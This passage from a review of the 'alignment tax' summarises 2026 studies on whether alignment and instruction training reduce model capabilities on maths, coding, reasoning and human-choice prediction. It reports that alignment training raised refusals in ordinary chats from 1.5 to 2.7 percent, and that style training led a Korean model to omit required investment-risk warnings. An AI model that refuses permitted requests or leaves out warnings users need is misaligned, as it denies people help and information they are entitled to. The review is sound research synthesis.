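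This agrees with the OpenAI scores, which fell with FeedME and showed no further general decline with PPO. But it is indirect evidence about RLHF, because the reinforcement learning here targeted maths problems rather than human preferences.

The same work shows a narrower loss, which depends on how many attempts the model gets. When reinforcement learning followed supervised fine-tuning, the model became more likely to solve a GSM8K problem at the first attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in 32 attempts. Varied attempts raise the second measure, called pass@32, because a model that tries many approaches is more likely to find one that works.

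In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) asked whether training a model to behave well has to weaken its other abilities. They replaced 5 percent of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. The comparison model received the same amount of computation and only the standard data.

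The altered model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment and benefit to users, and none of the four ability scores fell. GPQA rose from 71.5 to 76.2 percent and SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, from 23.4 to 30.5. The gains in competition maths (4.8 points) and instruction following (1.2 points) were within sampling error. A modest drawback was that refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent.

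This small change in the data did no visible harm, but the comparison can't show whether reinforcement learning as a whole harmed the models, because both went through it. The gain in software engineering is harder to explain, since the added conversations were not meant to teach programming.

### Where base models still come out ahead

Some 2026 papers describe a broad advantage for base models. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) write that base models outperform aligned ones on reasoning benchmarks, and give this as an example of the alignment tax. They cite *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), by Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, whose results are more mixed.

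Munjal and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of open models with up to a trillion parameters. On GSM8K, with no examples in the prompt, the tuned version of Llama3-70B scored 32.7 points below its base model. With eight worked examples, the gap shrank to about 4 points, with the tuned version at 91.5 and the base model at 95.4. This reverses the pattern at the FeedME step, where the loss appeared when the prompt had examples.

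The tuned and base models also answered under different conditions. Each had 20 attempts, and one correct answer was enough. The researchers used ordinary random sampling for the tuned models, but for the base models they forced each attempt to start with a different word or word fragment, which guarantees some variety. They left testing both kinds with the same method to future work and said they made no causal claim about instruction tuning.

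On MedCalc, a test of clinical calculations, the base version led in six of eight pairs. Two of the largest leads, 33 points for Llama3-3B and 23 for SmolLM-3B, look doubtful because these unrelated base models have scores identical to the second decimal in six of seven categories, which suggests a copying error. On Math-500, the choice of grading software mattered more than tuning for Qwen3-14B, whose base version led by 10.8 points under one grader and by 0.8 under another.

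Shapira and colleagues have better evidence for a different loss, in the ability to predict real people's choices. They tested 120 pairs of base and aligned models on bargaining and other games with several rounds. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 usable comparisons, and it still won by about five to one when both models received the same prompt format. In bargaining, the gap was wider among larger models.

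The result reversed in one-shot games, where the aligned model did better in 57 of 71 pairs. Shapira and colleagues take this as evidence against a general loss of ability, which should have hurt the aligned models in both settings. They think that alignment moves a model's predictions towards how people ought to behave, and that people stray further from that once they have a history with an opponent.

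Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, trained a model to write brief prose instead of long lists, which cut its median answer from more than 1,300 characters to about 150. On questions about investments, the model then left out more of the required warnings, such as the risk of losing the principal. The share it included fell by about 22 percentage points, mostly because its answers were shorter.

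Han then told both models how long their answers should be. At 400 and 800 characters, the trained model was only 3 to 5 points behind, and at 100 and 200 there was no clear difference. The base model also leaves out warnings when it has to be brief. The warning results are less certain because Han could not confirm afterwards which model had produced which answers. On a Korean test of social bias, accuracy on questions with a definite answer was 88.2 percent for the base model and 89.8 percent after the style training.

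Han also repeated one training recipe three times with different random seeds. The rate at which the model answered questions it should have left open changed by −2.5, −0.6 and +1.7 points. With this much variation, a difference of a few points between single training runs may be due to chance.

### Different definitions of the tax

These studies use different starting points and count different things as losses.

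| Study | Compared with | Training under test | Where a loss would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Earlier OpenAI model | FeedME, PPO or chat training, partly undisclosed | Language-understanding scores |
| Lin and colleagues | Instruction-tuned model | RLHF | Reading, translation and common sense |
| Huang and colleagues | Reasoning model | Supervised safety training | Maths and science scores |
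| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Model with equal computation and standard data | 5 percent alignment data | Science, maths, coding and instruction following |
| Munjal and colleagues | Base model | All later training | One correct answer in 20 attempts |
| Shapira and colleagues | Base model | All later training | Prediction of human choices |
| Han | Base model | Training in writing style | Required warnings and withheld answers |

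The same score can be evidence for or against an alignment tax, depending on which earlier model it is compared with. After SafeChain training, s1.1-32B scored 7 points lower on average than it had before that training, but 16 points higher than before any reasoning training. On BIG-Bench Hard, text-davinci-003 scored 3 points lower than code-davinci-002 but 3.5 points higher than text-davinci-002.
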